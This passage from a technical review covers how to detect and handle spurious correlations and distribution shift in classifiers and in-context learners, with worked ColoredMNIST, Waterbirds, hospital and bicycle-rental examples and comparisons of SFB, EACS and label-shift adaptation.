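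*UNMASK* (2026) tests whether a trained text classifier relies on a suspected cue by using examples that contain the cue but whose correct label isn't the one associated with it. It compares how often the classifier predicts that label on these examples and on examples without the cue. Suppose a classifier calls 60 of 200 negative reviews containing the word "water" positive (30%), but only 40 of 400 negative reviews without it (10%). A standard test for two proportions gives $z = 6.2$, so the difference is far larger than chance would explain. Testers could run the same comparison on the queries of an in-context learner.

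*UNMASK* uses this only as a screening step, then checks the remaining cues with counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the examples. Reviews that mention water might be about gentle nature films, whose negative reviews are politely worded and easy to mistake for positive ones. Changing only the word "water" would show whether the word or the polite wording causes the errors. Neither step can find a cue that is not on the list of candidates.

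### Changing the context or the query

Changing the context while keeping the query fixed can show where a shortcut came from, as it can with language model prompts. For a context of 512 labelled Waterbirds images, testers could make the background match the bird in 90%, 50% and then 10% of the images. The context length and label balance should stay the same so that only the correlation changes. If the model classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird with the 90% context but not with the others, the shortcut came from the context.

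If the context is unlabelled, testers need to reverse the correlation in the images themselves. In ColoredMNIST, they could replace a set of 100 images in which shape and colour agree in 70 with a set of 100 in which they agree in 30. Changing only the overall number of red images would not reverse the correlation.

Predictions also change for reasons unrelated to the correlation. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring what they call routing stability, which is how far a model's adapted behaviour moves when the context changes in a way that should not matter:

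$$RSt(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \Pi_c}\, d\big(\rho(c), \rho(\pi(c))\big)$$

The function $\rho$ describes the adapted behaviour, such as the model's internal weighting of its components, and $d$ measures the distance between two behaviours. $\Pi_c$ is a set of harmless changes, such as reordering the examples. A higher value means less stability, despite the name. A similar measurement gives a baseline for the context test. If a fresh context from the same environment changes 4% of predictions and a context with the correlation reversed changes 25%, the reversal probably explains most of the difference.

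Changing the context cannot reveal a shortcut stored in the model's weights. An ideal ICRM model trained on the two ordinary environments of ColoredMNIST would predict the label from colour given either context, so its best guesses would not change. Testers therefore also need to change the spurious feature in the query, for example by recolouring the digit, while keeping the context fixed.

| Reversing the correlation in the context | Changing the feature in the query | Likely explanation |
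|---|---|---|
| Changes the prediction | Changes the prediction | The model uses the feature and learns how from the context |
| No effect | Changes the prediction | The model uses the feature by a rule stored in its weights |
| Changes the prediction | No effect | The context affects the use of other features |
| No effect | No effect | The model does not rely on the feature for this query |

Testers should compare probabilities as well as labels, since a feature can strongly affect the probabilities without changing the predicted label. Finding an influence does not show that it is harmful. For example, a model trained on both ordinary and reversed environments should change how it uses colour when the context shows a reversal, because this raises its accuracy in the reversed environment to 90%.

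Vlontzos and colleagues used a version of the query test for tables, dividing the effect of replacing a hospital's equipment artefact by the effect of replacing the causal signal. They prove that this ratio is uninformative when the two are added together in a single measurement. Suppose the measurement is $X = C + \alpha S$, where $C$ is the patient's true value and $S$ the artefact, and a linear model predicts $wX$. Changing the artefact by $\Delta S$ moves the prediction by $w\alpha\Delta S$, and changing the true value by $\Delta C$ moves it by $w\Delta C$. The weight $w$ cancels:

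$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|w\alpha\Delta S|}{\mathbb{E}\,|w\Delta C|} = \alpha\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta S|}{\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta C|}$$

The ratio is then the same for every linear model, whatever correlation it learned.

Even when the two signals have separate columns, a model that gave them equal weight in the main experiments would have a ratio of about 1.52 rather than 1. The artefact's mean differed by 1.5 between the environments of the query and the replacement, so replacing the artefact usually caused a larger change than replacing the causal signal.

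Researchers should also report the two effects separately, because the ratio of the artefact's effect to the cause's effect can fall either when the model stops using the artefact or when it responds more to the cause. When Vlontzos and colleagues added context rows with replaced artefacts, the ratio fell for both reasons. The artefact's effect on TabPFN's predictions fell from 1.891 to 0.053, and the causal signal's effect rose from 0.144 to 1.347.

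The ratio is a useful but imperfect guide to errors in new environments. Across the settings tested, it correlated with the loss of performance in those environments at 0.81 for TabPFN and 0.78 for ridge regression. But when the researchers gave ridge regression extra context rows based on the causal signal alone, its ratio rose from 3.56 to 4.00 even though its error in new environments fell from 5.15 to 3.80.

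In real data, testers rarely know which part of a measurement is the artefact. Vlontzos and colleagues tried to estimate this in data on 16,382 human pancreas cells from five sequencing technologies. They summarised the measurements as principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. For each component, they divided the variance between technologies by the variance between cell types. They treated five components with a ratio above 1 as artefact and eight with a ratio below 0.08 as signal.

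They then introduced a link between the strongest of these artefact components and the outcome. The standard in-context learner had a sensitivity ratio of 3.4 ± 2.3, which indicates that it relied on the artefact on average. The wide spread suggests that a single run could fail to show this reliance. The procedure also requires knowing the cell types as well as the technologies, and it could misclassify a real biological difference as an artefact if one technology was used on different kinds of patients.

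### Looking inside the model

Testers with access to a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the spurious feature from them. The examples need background labels but not bird labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues used probes at several layers to show that their corrected model filtered out the background. They evaluated the probes on 512 validation examples, so an accuracy of 65% would have a standard error of about two percentage points, and small differences between layers mean little.

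A probe can show that a layer contains information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a layer holds one number for the bird and another for the background, and the next layer uses only the number for the bird. A probe of the first layer would identify the background perfectly, even though the background has no effect on the prediction.

A failed probe does not show that the information is absent either. For example, two activations might have the same sign when the background is water and opposite signs when it is land. A linear probe on those two activations could do no better than guessing, but a later layer could combine them and recover the background.

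Changing the activations is a stronger test. Testers can remove the component that encodes the background and check whether predictions change, especially for birds on the wrong background. Yao and colleagues recommend measuring behaviour before and after an edit and checking for side effects on unrelated abilities. Otherwise, damage to the model's recognition of the bird could be mistaken for reliance on the background.

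The review also describes sparse autoencoders, which extract concepts from language models as groups of activations. They might help testers find cues that nobody thought to annotate. But people would still have to decide which concepts are spurious and test whether they affect the predictions.

### Holding out an environment

When the training data come from several labelled environments, testers can hold out each one in turn, train on the others and measure performance on the held-out environment. At least one environment should reverse the suspected correlation, because ARM's failure on ColoredMNIST appeared only in the environment that reversed it.

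For a learner that uses context, testers should also vary where the context comes from. Drawing both the context and the queries from the new environment tests whether the model can adapt to it. Testers can also take the context from a familiar environment and the queries from the new one, to see what happens when conditions change after the model has adapted. An ideal context reader trained on all three ColoredMNIST environments would score 90% on reversed queries after a reversed context, but 10% after a context from the 90% environment.

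Yao and colleagues suggest similar stress tests for missing measurements. Hospitals order different laboratory tests, so a model may learn that patients who had a particular test are more likely to be ill, whatever the result. Testers can train the model under one hospital's ordering policy and evaluate it under another's. They can also remove the indicators of which measurements are missing, to measure how much the model's performance depends on them.

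The review summarises the damage from such changes in a robustness score, the largest increase in risk across a chosen family $Q$ of test distributions:

$$RS(\hat f; Q) = \sup_{\tilde D \in Q}\big[R_{\tilde D}(\hat f) - R_{D_{\text{test}}}(\hat f)\big]$$

The robustness score depends on which environments the family includes. Suppose the reference is the 80% environment of ColoredMNIST and the risk is the error rate. If the family includes environments where colour matches the label between 70% and 90% of the time, a predictor that follows colour scores 10 points. If it also includes match rates as low as 10%, the same predictor scores 70 points. A coin toss scores zero in both cases, so the robustness score should be reported alongside the error rate.

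Testing on held-out environments cannot expose a correlation that is the same in all of them. If every hospital in the data puts the same mark on scans of severe cases, a model that relies on the mark will pass each test. Poor performance in a held-out environment may also come from blurred images or noisier labels, even if no spurious feature has changed. Training another model on labelled data from that environment gives some idea of how hard the environment is, though that model may also use the local spurious correlation.

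### Missing annotations and environment labels

Most datasets do not record which features are spurious or where the correlations change. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that if all the training data come from one environment, annotations of the spurious feature are generally necessary to tell it from a stable one. Several methods try to divide pooled data into environments automatically. However, *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) points out that defining good environments requires knowing which correlations are spurious, which is what researchers need the environments to identify.

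*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that a learner cannot learn invariant features without a division into environments unless it has further assumptions or information. In ColoredMNIST's two training environments combined, for example, colour matches the label in 85% of images and shape in 75%. If the images are divided by whether colour matches the label, colour matches in all of one group and none of the other, while shape matches in 75% of each. Colour then looks unstable and shape looks stable.

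Dividing the same images by whether shape matches the label gives the opposite result. Shape matches the label in 100% of one group and 0% of the other, while colour matches it in 85% of each. A method that selects stable features would keep colour and discard shape. The labelled images alone are not enough to determine which division is right.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) uses a reference model to choose between such divisions, looking for the one where the relation between the model's features and the label differs most across environments. If the reference model uses only colour, the method can separate the images where colour matches the label from those where it does not. These two groups differ much more than the original environments, where colour matches the label in 80% and 90% of images.

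The method depends on the reference model having learned the spurious feature. The paper proves that the contrast is greatest when the reference model uses only that feature. It also reports that the method still worked on Waterbirds when the reference model used a mixture of features, though without a guarantee. If the stable feature is easier to learn, the method may treat it as the spurious one. A successful division is therefore evidence about what the reference model learned, but judging whether that feature is spurious still requires outside knowledge.

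*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) finds the same problem in graphs, which represent objects such as molecules as connected points. If each graph consists of a stable part and a spurious part, swapping which part is stable and which is spurious can leave the training data unchanged. In tests of this case, two methods for inferring environments, MoleOOD and GIL, failed to recover the environments and did worse than ERM. Extra information about the graphs could rule out the wrong answer, but it is often expensive or unavailable, and checking that it meets the necessary conditions requires further assumptions.

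Matymov and colleagues create environments by transforming the data instead of dividing it. While training the model, their method learns a distribution over transformations, such as image rotations or changes in the strength of a colour correlation. They report better worst-case accuracy on standard benchmarks. The learned distribution also shows which transformations the method favoured.

But researchers must still choose the possible transformations. Rotating birds would not reveal reliance on the background, and varying the strength of a colour correlation requires someone to suspect colour. The method's guarantee has a similar limit. For losses between 0 and 1, it adds $\sqrt{\rho/2}$ to the bound on the expected loss, where $\rho$ measures how far the test environments may be from the learned distribution. At $\rho = 2$ this term reaches 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound is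 useless. If the test includes a transformation that the learned distribution gives zero probability, $\rho$ is infinite.

### Recognising a new environment without labels

Müller and colleagues developed a detector that needs only unlabelled inputs at test time. Their model contains a set encoder, a network that produces the same summary of a set of inputs whatever their order. The detector measures the distance between the summary of a new set and the nearest summaries from the training environments. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the detector treats the environment as new.

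The threshold is based on validation data from the familiar environments. In the ColoredMNIST experiment, each set had 1,024 images, and the detector used the five nearest neighbours. Its threshold was the 95th percentile of the validation distances, so it should flag about 5% of familiar sets by mistake.

The researchers used the detector to choose between an ordinary model, for environments that looked familiar, and an invariant model, for those that looked new. For comparison, they also made the choice using features of a single image. The table shows accuracy (%).

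| Method | Familiar environments | Reversed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 84.6 | 10.2 |
| Invariant model | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Choice from a set of images | 84.1 | 73.1 |
| Choice from a single image | 84.0 | 14.0 |

The set-based choice kept nearly all the ordinary model's accuracy in familiar environments and matched the invariant model after the reversal. The small loss in familiar environments is about what the threshold should cause, since using the invariant model 5% of the time would lower accuracy from 84.6% to 84.0%. The single-image detector hardly detected the reversal. Its score of 14.0% is consistent with choosing the invariant model for about 6% of reversed images, barely more than its false-alarm rate.

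However, Müller and colleagues assumed that a good invariant model was already available. They trained theirs on a version of the data in which colour was unrelated to the label, so they had to know that colour was the spurious feature. They suggest that invariant learning could supply such a model, but this would probably work less well. TCRI, for example, did little better than guessing in the reversed environment. Even perfect detection would not make the combined system more accurate than the invariant model it switches to.

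They also tested the detector on more than 17,000 records of bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012. The models predicted the number of rentals from the weather and the time, with the seasons as environments. When winter was left out of training, the mean squared error rose from 2.09 in the training seasons to 5.7 in winter for the model that used context, and from 2.21 to 6.08 for the model without context.

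The set-based detector separated winter from the familiar seasons perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, compared with 58.2% for the detector that used single inputs, where guessing would give 50%. One cold hour could belong to autumn or spring, but a large set of winter hours looks different from a set from either season. The detector can therefore flag conditions in which predictions get worse, but the result does not show that a spurious correlation caused the errors, which might come from predicting rentals in colder weather than the model had seen.

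### How many images are needed?

The number of images needed to tell two environments apart depends on how different the environments look. Shape and colour agree on 65% of images in the 80% environment of ColoredMNIST and on 30% in the reversed environment. A simple rule is to choose the 80% environment if shape and colour agree on at least half of the images in a sample. With 22 images, this rule is wrong 4.7% of the time in the 80% environment and 3.9% of the time in the reversed one.

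Telling the 80% environment from the 90% one, where the agreement rate is 70%, takes close to 1,000 images, as the earlier calculation showed. For an error rate of 5%, the required number is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\,\big(\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)} + \sqrt{a_2(1-a_2)}\big)}{a_1 - a_2}\right)^2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two agreement rates. The difference between the rates is seven times smaller than before, so the sample must be nearly fifty times larger. The sets of 1,024 images that Müller and colleagues used are therefore large enough even for the harder comparison, and much larger than necessary to detect the reversal.

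These numbers assume that the detector recognises every shape and colour correctly. If it misreads 10% of the shapes at random, the measured agreement rates become 34%, 62% and 66%. Detecting the reversal then takes a little over 30 images, and telling the two ordinary environments apart takes about 1,550. A learned summary may need even more images.

### New environments that do no harm

A detector of new environments can flag an environment where the ordinary model is more accurate than it was in training. Suppose colour matches the label 99% of the time in a new version of ColoredMNIST. Shape and colour would then agree on 74.5% of images, more often than in either training environment. A detector sensitive enough to pick up this difference would trigger a switch from a model that is right 99% of the time to an invariant model that is right at most 75% of the time.

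The detector can also make the opposite error and raise no alarm when a model relies on a harmful correlation in a familiar environment. If the relation between inputs and labels reverses while the inputs look the same, no detector that uses only the inputs can detect the change.

*Failing Loudly* (2018) distinguishes malignant shifts, which damage a model's predictions, from benign ones, which hardly affect them. It suggests training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, then getting correct labels for the inputs it most confidently classifies as new. If the original model does badly on these, the shift may be malignant. This method needs few labels, but it can overstate the damage because it tests the model on the most unusual inputs.

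When a model moves from the 90% to the 80% environment of ColoredMNIST, shape and colour disagree more often, so the images where they disagree look most clearly new. A model that follows colour is right on only 57% of these images but on 80% of all images in the new environment. Labelling a random sample would therefore give a fairer estimate of its accuracy than labelling only the images that look new.

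Repeated testing creates further false alarms. If nothing changes, a detector that runs an independent test each day with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) criticises the repeated use of one-off tests and asks when a rise in a deployed model's risk justifies retraining or re-evaluating it. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) extends that approach to unlabelled data. It aims to detect shifts that increase the model's error, while controlling the rate of false alarms. Like any estimate of error without labels, this depends on assumptions about the shift.

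A few labels can replace those assumptions when accuracy falls sharply. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time in familiar environments and 10% of the time after a reversal. If testers label five random images from the new environment and check whether the model gets at least three right, they will mistake one case for the other less than 3% of the time. They would need about 170 labelled images to distinguish a drop to 75% from no drop and be wrong only 5% of the time. To find out whether colour caused the drop, they would also need to check whether the errors occur mainly on images whose colour is associated with the wrong label.

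## How can a learner use context without being misled?

Researchers disagree about whether a learner should use spurious features. Some would discard them because their relation to the label may change without warning. Others say this wastes information, and want a learner to use a spurious feature whenever it can find out how that feature relates to the label in the current environment.

### Should a learner discard spurious features?

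Discarding spurious features can protect a learner against the worst case. If the learner observes every cause of the outcome, and environments may differ in any way that leaves the effect of those causes unchanged, no predictor has a lower worst-case squared error than the best one that uses only the causes. This predictor also needs no data from the new environment, so it works for the first patient at a new hospital. Because it doesn't use context, it can't apply an outdated rule from it. On ColoredMNIST, an ideal predictor that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every environment, whereas one that follows colour falls to 10% when the correlation between colour and label reverses.

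Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) argue the opposite in *Beyond Invariance*, using the example of medical tests. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If 1% of a hospital's patients have the disease, a patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having it. If 30% have it, the chance is 79%. The rate of disease varies between hospitals and between groups of patients, so a feature that reveals a patient's group is spurious. But a doctor who ignored this information would badly misjudge many positive results.

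The worst-case guarantee also fails when the data omit a cause, as in Zuo and Wang's linear example, where a laboratory test is a proxy for an unmeasured physiological state. They cite studies, including Nastl and Hardt (2024), in which predictors that used only causal features or were trained to be invariant often did no better than ERM, even when the test environments differed substantially from the training environments.

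Missing causes could explain this finding, and if they do, discarding spurious features would reduce accuracy in practice. Salaudeen and Koyejo's explanation, that the correlations ERM uses rarely fail to hold in popular benchmarks, could also be true of some datasets.

The two sides are also partly arguing about different predictors. The worst-case argument applies to a fixed rule for using colour, which must fail in some environment. A learner that uses its context could change the rule, although the ideal ICRM model can only apply rules that appeared in training. Three methods try to make adaptation safer by limiting what the context can change. The first lets it change only the rule for the spurious features, the second only the choice of input variables, and the third only the assumed frequency of each combination of label and spurious feature.

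### A weak teacher and a better student

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* introduces Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), in which a stable predictor acts as a teacher. During training, a network learns two sets of features. One penalty encourages the first set to have the same relation to the label in every training environment, and another encourages the two sets to be independent given the label. In a new environment, SFB uses unlabelled inputs as follows:

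1. The teacher, which sees only the stable features, gives each input a probability for each label. These probabilities serve as pseudo-labels.
2. A second classifier, the student, learns to predict the pseudo-labels from the spurious features.
3. SFB corrects the student's probabilities for the teacher's mistakes.
4. SFB combines the evidence from teacher and student.

The student has to learn from the spurious features alone. If SFB trained the combined predictor on the pseudo-labels, the best solution would give the spurious features no weight, because the teacher already predicts its own labels as well as possible.

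The correction treats each pseudo-label $\hat Y$ as a random draw with the teacher's probabilities. If $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are the probabilities that this draw is correct when the true label is 0 or 1, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid X_U) = \frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid X_U) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}$$

In the reversed environment of ColoredMNIST, an ideal teacher gives label 1 a probability of 75% for the digits 5 to 9 and 25% for the others. A pseudo-label drawn with these probabilities is correct 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$), so $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are both 0.625. SFB can calculate both values without true labels if the teacher's probabilities are accurate. In this environment, 10% of the red digits have label 1, but 40% get the pseudo-label 1 ($0.1 \times 0.625 + 0.9 \times 0.375$). The correction recovers the true figure, since $(0.4 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 =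 0.1$.

Without the correction, even an ideal student would not improve accuracy. SFB combines the two classifiers by adding their log-odds and subtracting those of the label's overall frequency, which are zero here. On this scale, shape has a weight of 1.10. The uncorrected figure of 40% would give reversed colour only 0.41, so the combined prediction would always follow shape and stay at 75% accuracy. The corrected figure of 10% gives reversed colour a weight of 2.20, and accuracy rises to 90%. The student can outperform its teacher because the teacher's mistakes are unrelated to colour, so they weaken the apparent relation between colour and label by a known amount, which SFB can undo.

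SFB came close to this ideal in the experiments. In the reversed environment, the stable predictor scored 70.6% and SFB scored 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a network that learned from labelled test images. SFB ran for several rounds, using each round's combined predictions as pseudo-labels for the next. A single round scored 78.0% on its own. Adding both the correction and calibration, which adjusts the teacher's probabilities to match its actual accuracy, raised this to 84.9%.

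Eastwood and colleagues also compared SFB with ordinary pseudo-labelling, which retrains a whole network on its own predictions. The table shows accuracy (%) for ERM, IRM (Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant method) and SFB.

| Colour matches label | ERM | ERM, retrained | IRM | IRM, retrained | SFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5 | 90.0 | 70.3 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 50.1 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 69.2 |
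| 10% | 16.4 | 9.9 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 88.7 |

After the reversal, retraining made ERM worse but raised IRM to 87.2%, so most of the benefit in that case came from having a stable teacher. SFB's main advantage is in the middle row, where colour carries no information. Retraining lowered IRM's accuracy there by six points, while SFB scored about the same as the original IRM.

The researchers used labelled images from the test environment to choose the settings of the stable predictors. This is common practice on ColoredMNIST, but a real user would not have these labels. They chose the settings for the adaptation using only the training environments.

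The gains were smaller on ordinary images. On PACS, adaptation added two to three points in each of the four styles, but the gains for paintings and sketches were within the noise. ERM, IRM and SFB all scored about 90% on Camelyon17. ERM had scored about 70% in earlier work and improved here mainly because of a lower learning rate and shorter training. Gupta and colleagues reported 68.6% for ERM on this dataset, so part of ICRM's 23-point lead may come from a poorly tuned baseline.

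### When the teacher is wrong

SFB can amplify a teacher's mistakes. Suppose shape reverses instead of colour, so shape matches the label 25% of the time and colour matches it 90%. The unlabelled images look just like those from the usual reversed environment. SFB would therefore adopt the reversed colour rule and be right only 10% of the time, compared with 25% for the teacher alone.

SFB can also fail when the stable and spurious features tend to be wrong together. Suppose shape matches the label on 75% of images and agrees with colour on 70%. SFB estimates that colour matches the label 90% of the time, but the true figure could be as low as 45%. In that case, SFB would follow colour and its accuracy would drop from 75% to 45%.

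Eastwood and colleagues suggest that SFB may tolerate some violations of the independence assumption. Their evidence includes an artificial dataset that violates it, on which SFB scored 88.6% and its stable predictor 74.9%. Each input has two bits, $X_S$ and $X_U$:

$$X_U = Y \oplus X_S \oplus B$$

A network that receives both bits can compute $X_S \oplus X_U$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. This feature equals $Y \oplus B$, where $B is random noise, so it is a noisy copy of the label and is independent of $X_S$ given the label. If the network learned this feature, as SFB's penalty encourages, the assumption held. The result is therefore weak evidence that SFB can work when the assumption fails.

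### Letting context choose the covariates

Zuo and Wang give the context less influence over the prediction. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), first fits one predictor for each candidate set of covariates on the pooled training data. These predictors then stay fixed. For each training environment, EACS measures the error of every predictor and summarizes the unlabelled covariates, for example by their variances and correlations.

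A gate learns to choose a set of covariates from the summary. It minimises the average error of the predictors it selects:

$$\hat S(g) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{z} g_z(u_j)\,\hat R_j(z)$$

Here $m$ is the number of training environments, $u_j$ is the summary of environment $j$, $g_z(u_j)$ is the weight that the gate gives to set $z$, and $\hat R_j(z)$ is the measured error of that set's predictor. In a new environment, the gate needs only the summary. EACS then uses either the predictor with the largest weight or a weighted average of all the predictors.

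In the laboratory example, including the test gives an error of 1.5 under normal conditions and 2.5 when the equipment is noisy, while leaving it out gives 2.0 in both cases. If the two conditions are equally common, the average error is 2.0 whether the test is always included or always left out. A gate that leaves the test out when its results vary unusually widely has an average error of 1.75. Because the gate is trained on the size of the errors, confusing two sets that perform almost equally well adds little to its training loss.

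Zuo and Wang bound how much worse the learned gate $\hat g$ can be than the best gate available to the method. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$S(\hat g) - \inf_g S(g) \le 4r_m + 2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} + 2a_n + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$$

The function $S$ is the expected error in a new environment, and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The term $r_m$ measures how easily the method could fit random noise across the training environments, so it is small when the method has few options. The term $a_n$ is the error from measuring each environment with only $n$ observations, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the shortfall if training does not find the best-fitting gate.

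The bound is loose for realistic numbers of environments. With 60 environments and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term alone is about a third of the largest possible loss, and reducing it to 5% of that loss would take about 2,400 environments. More patients per hospital would not shrink this term. The bound also assumes that the training and test environments come from the same population, so it does not cover a new kind of shift.

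### Why fewer choices can be safer

A contextual predictor, which adjusts every coefficient based on the summary, is more flexible than EACS. It can gradually reduce the weight of a laboratory test as the equipment gets noisier, whereas EACS can only choose between fixed predictors or average them. But the contextual predictor must learn which coefficients should stay the same and how the others should change, and it must extrapolate when a shift is stronger than any in training.

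Suppose the best weight for the test falls from 0.5 to 0.3 as the spread of its results rises from 2 to 4. A linear rule that fits these values reaches zero at a spread of 7 and turns negative beyond that, although the best weight for a very noisy test is close to zero. EACS cannot extrapolate in this way because its coefficients stay within the range of those in its fixed predictors.

Zuo and Wang compared the two approaches in simulations of their linear example. The table shows the average squared error over 1,000 repetitions.

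| Setting | EACS | Contextual predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Training shifts as strong as test shifts | 2.11 | 1.81 |
| Same, with 8 irrelevant covariates | 2.15 | 3.02 |
| Training shifts at most half as strong | 2.11 | 2.36 |
| No shifts in training | 2.42 | 3.45 |

The contextual predictor did better than EACS when training covered the test shifts and every covariate mattered. EACS did better when there were five or more irrelevant covariates, or when the training shifts were much weaker than those at test time. When training contained no shifts, EACS had the same error as always including the spurious covariate, because it had no training examples in which that covariate made predictions worse. With very noisy outcomes and only five training environments per type of shift, EACS had a higher error than always including the spurious covariate (2.80 against 2.49).

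The contextual predictor also had the lowest error in one of two applications to real data. The task was to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather measurements, with each of 730 days as an environment. Ordinary least squares had an error of 35.08, EACS 33.78 and the contextual predictor 30.37. A method that searched for invariant covariates found none, predicted a constant, and had an error of 47.44. Because the summaries used the whole day's weather, a forecaster would have to estimate them to make predictions in the morning.

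The other application predicted the logarithm of people's incomes from census records. The 51 environments were mostly US states, and the data had 590 columns of covariates, too many to try every set. Zuo and Wang therefore used a version of EACS that multiplies each covariate by a weight between 0 and 1. Their bound does not cover this version. The errors were 0.6140 for EACS, 0.6134 for the contextual predictor and 0.6165 for least squares. These differences are small compared with the variation between groups of states.

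The choice of summary affected the contextual predictor much more than EACS. Both methods had learned their summaries from the data. When Zuo and Wang used a fixed list of averages and proportions instead, the contextual predictor's error rose to 1.1792, while EACS's error was 0.6152. Most of the increase came from Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. The contextual predictor's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for least squares.

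The restriction that protects EACS also limits what it can gain from context, because EACS can drop a spurious feature but cannot reverse how it uses one. Suppose the 90%, 80% and reversed environments of ColoredMNIST appear equally often in training. Colour matches the label in 60% of the pooled data, so the fixed predictor based on colour always predicts label 1 for red. Choosing the most accurate fixed predictor in each environment would give 90%, 80% and 75% accuracy, whereas an ideal ICRM model could score 90% in the reversed environment. If training included only the first two environments, the gate would not learn to drop colour, and EACS would score 10% after the reversal.

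### Adjusting to a new mix of groups

Sun and colleagues take another approach, called test-time label-shift adaptation. They treat each combination of label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land, as a separate group. They assume that the images within each group look the same in every environment and that only the frequencies of the groups change. If $y$ is the label, $z$ the spurious feature, $p_s$ a probability in training and $p_t$ one in the new environment, then

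$$p_t(y,z \mid x) \propto p_s(y,z \mid x)\,\frac{p_t(y,z)}{p_s(y,z)}$$

Suppose that 95% of the birds in training match their background, so the two matching groups each make up 47.5% of the images and the two conflicting groups 2.5% each. For a blurred bird on land, the classifier gives a probability of 90% to "landbird on land" and 10% to "waterbird on land". If all four groups are equally common in the new environment, the method multiplies the 90% by 0.25/0.475 and the 10% by 0.25/0.025. After rescaling, the probability that the bird is a waterbird is 68%.

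The method estimates the new frequencies from unlabelled images. It starts with the training frequencies, computes the group probabilities for every image, and averages them to get a new estimate. It repeats the last two steps until the estimate settles. This works well only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, so Sun and colleagues calibrate them on labelled validation data. They also train the classifier as if the groups were equally common, which discourages it from using the background as a shortcut.

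In one version of ColoredMNIST, the training data came from one environment, where only 5% of images broke the usual link between colour and label. The 21 test environments ranged from a perfect correlation to a complete reversal. Adaptation did as well as invariant classifiers when colour and label were unrelated, and better in the other environments. The results were similar on chest X-rays, where the label was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the spurious feature was the patient's sex.

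On standard datasets, the benefit of adaptation depended on how much the groups' frequencies changed between training and test. In Waterbirds, conflicting groups are far more common in the test set than in the training set, and adaptation scored 95.2% on average, compared with 93.2% for ERM. In CelebA and MultiNLI, the frequencies hardly change, and the two methods scored about the same. On CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments, adaptation scored 85.0% and ERM 88.0%.

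When measuring worst-group accuracy, Sun and colleagues turned adaptation off and used the classifier trained for equally common groups. Adapting to the test environment improves average accuracy but can reduce accuracy on small groups. If 95% of birds in the new environment matched their background, the method would classify the blurred bird as a landbird and would often misclassify waterbirds on land.

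The method also fails when the appearance of a group changes. Suppose a shadow appears on the scans of 80% of patients with a disease and 20% of those without it, and half of all patients have the disease. A patient with the shadow then has an 80% chance of having the disease. At a second hospital, the disease is equally common, but an older scanner produces the shadow in 40% of healthy patients, so the shadow is on 60% of scans. The method would estimate that two thirds of patients have the disease and raise the probability for a patient with the shadow to 89%, when the correct value is 67%.

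### What each method needs

The three methods depend on different information in training and different assumptions about the new environment.

| Method | Needed in training | Must not change | Can handle a reversal absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFB | A reliable stable predictor | Relation between stable features and label | Yes |
| EACS | Environments where the correlation breaks | Link between the summary and the best covariates | No |
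| Label-shift adaptation | Labelled groups, including the rare ones | Appearance of each group | Yes |

SFB needs no annotations of the spurious feature, but it does need a stable predictor, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. Methods that learn stable predictors are unreliable, and TCRI did little better than guessing on the reversed digits. Label-shift adaptation is easier to apply when hospitals already record attributes such as age and sex. In a preliminary experiment, Sun and colleagues still got good results on the group benchmarks with up to 90% of the annotations missing. But someone must have recorded the spurious feature, and the classifier can't learn from a group that has no training examples.

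EACS can be used without a known stable feature or annotations of the spurious one. However, it needs many environments, including some where the correlation fails, so it is unsuitable for a hospital that has data only from its own wards. If an invariant model is available, a user could add a detector that switches to that model in environments unlike any in training.

All three methods assume the queries come from the same environment as the context. Suppose the colours in ColoredMNIST return to their usual 90% match after a model has adapted to the reversal. Ideal versions of SFB and label-shift adaptation would then be right only 10% of the time. EACS would still be right 75% of the time if it had learned to drop colour after a reversal. In their controlled tests, Sun and colleagues estimated the group frequencies from the same images they used to measure performance, so those tests could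 not detect this failure.

### Correlations that hold but should not be used

These methods are all designed to lower error in the current environment, so they will use a correlation that holds there even if using it is unfair or it is likely to disappear soon. They don't provide a way to determine whether using a correlation is acceptable.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that relying on features such as a patient's sex may be wrong, or even illegal, because it conflicts with equal treatment. They reply that the goal of equal treatment is often for models to work well for very different populations, and that adaptation serves this goal. This reasonably answers concerns about accuracy, but not the objection that similar patients should get similar decisions. Suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women at a clinic have fluid around their lungs, and a scan fits illness and health equally well.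 An adapted model would give a man with this scan a 60% probability of illness and a woman with the same scan 40%. If the clinic treats everyone above 50%, it will treat the man but not the woman.

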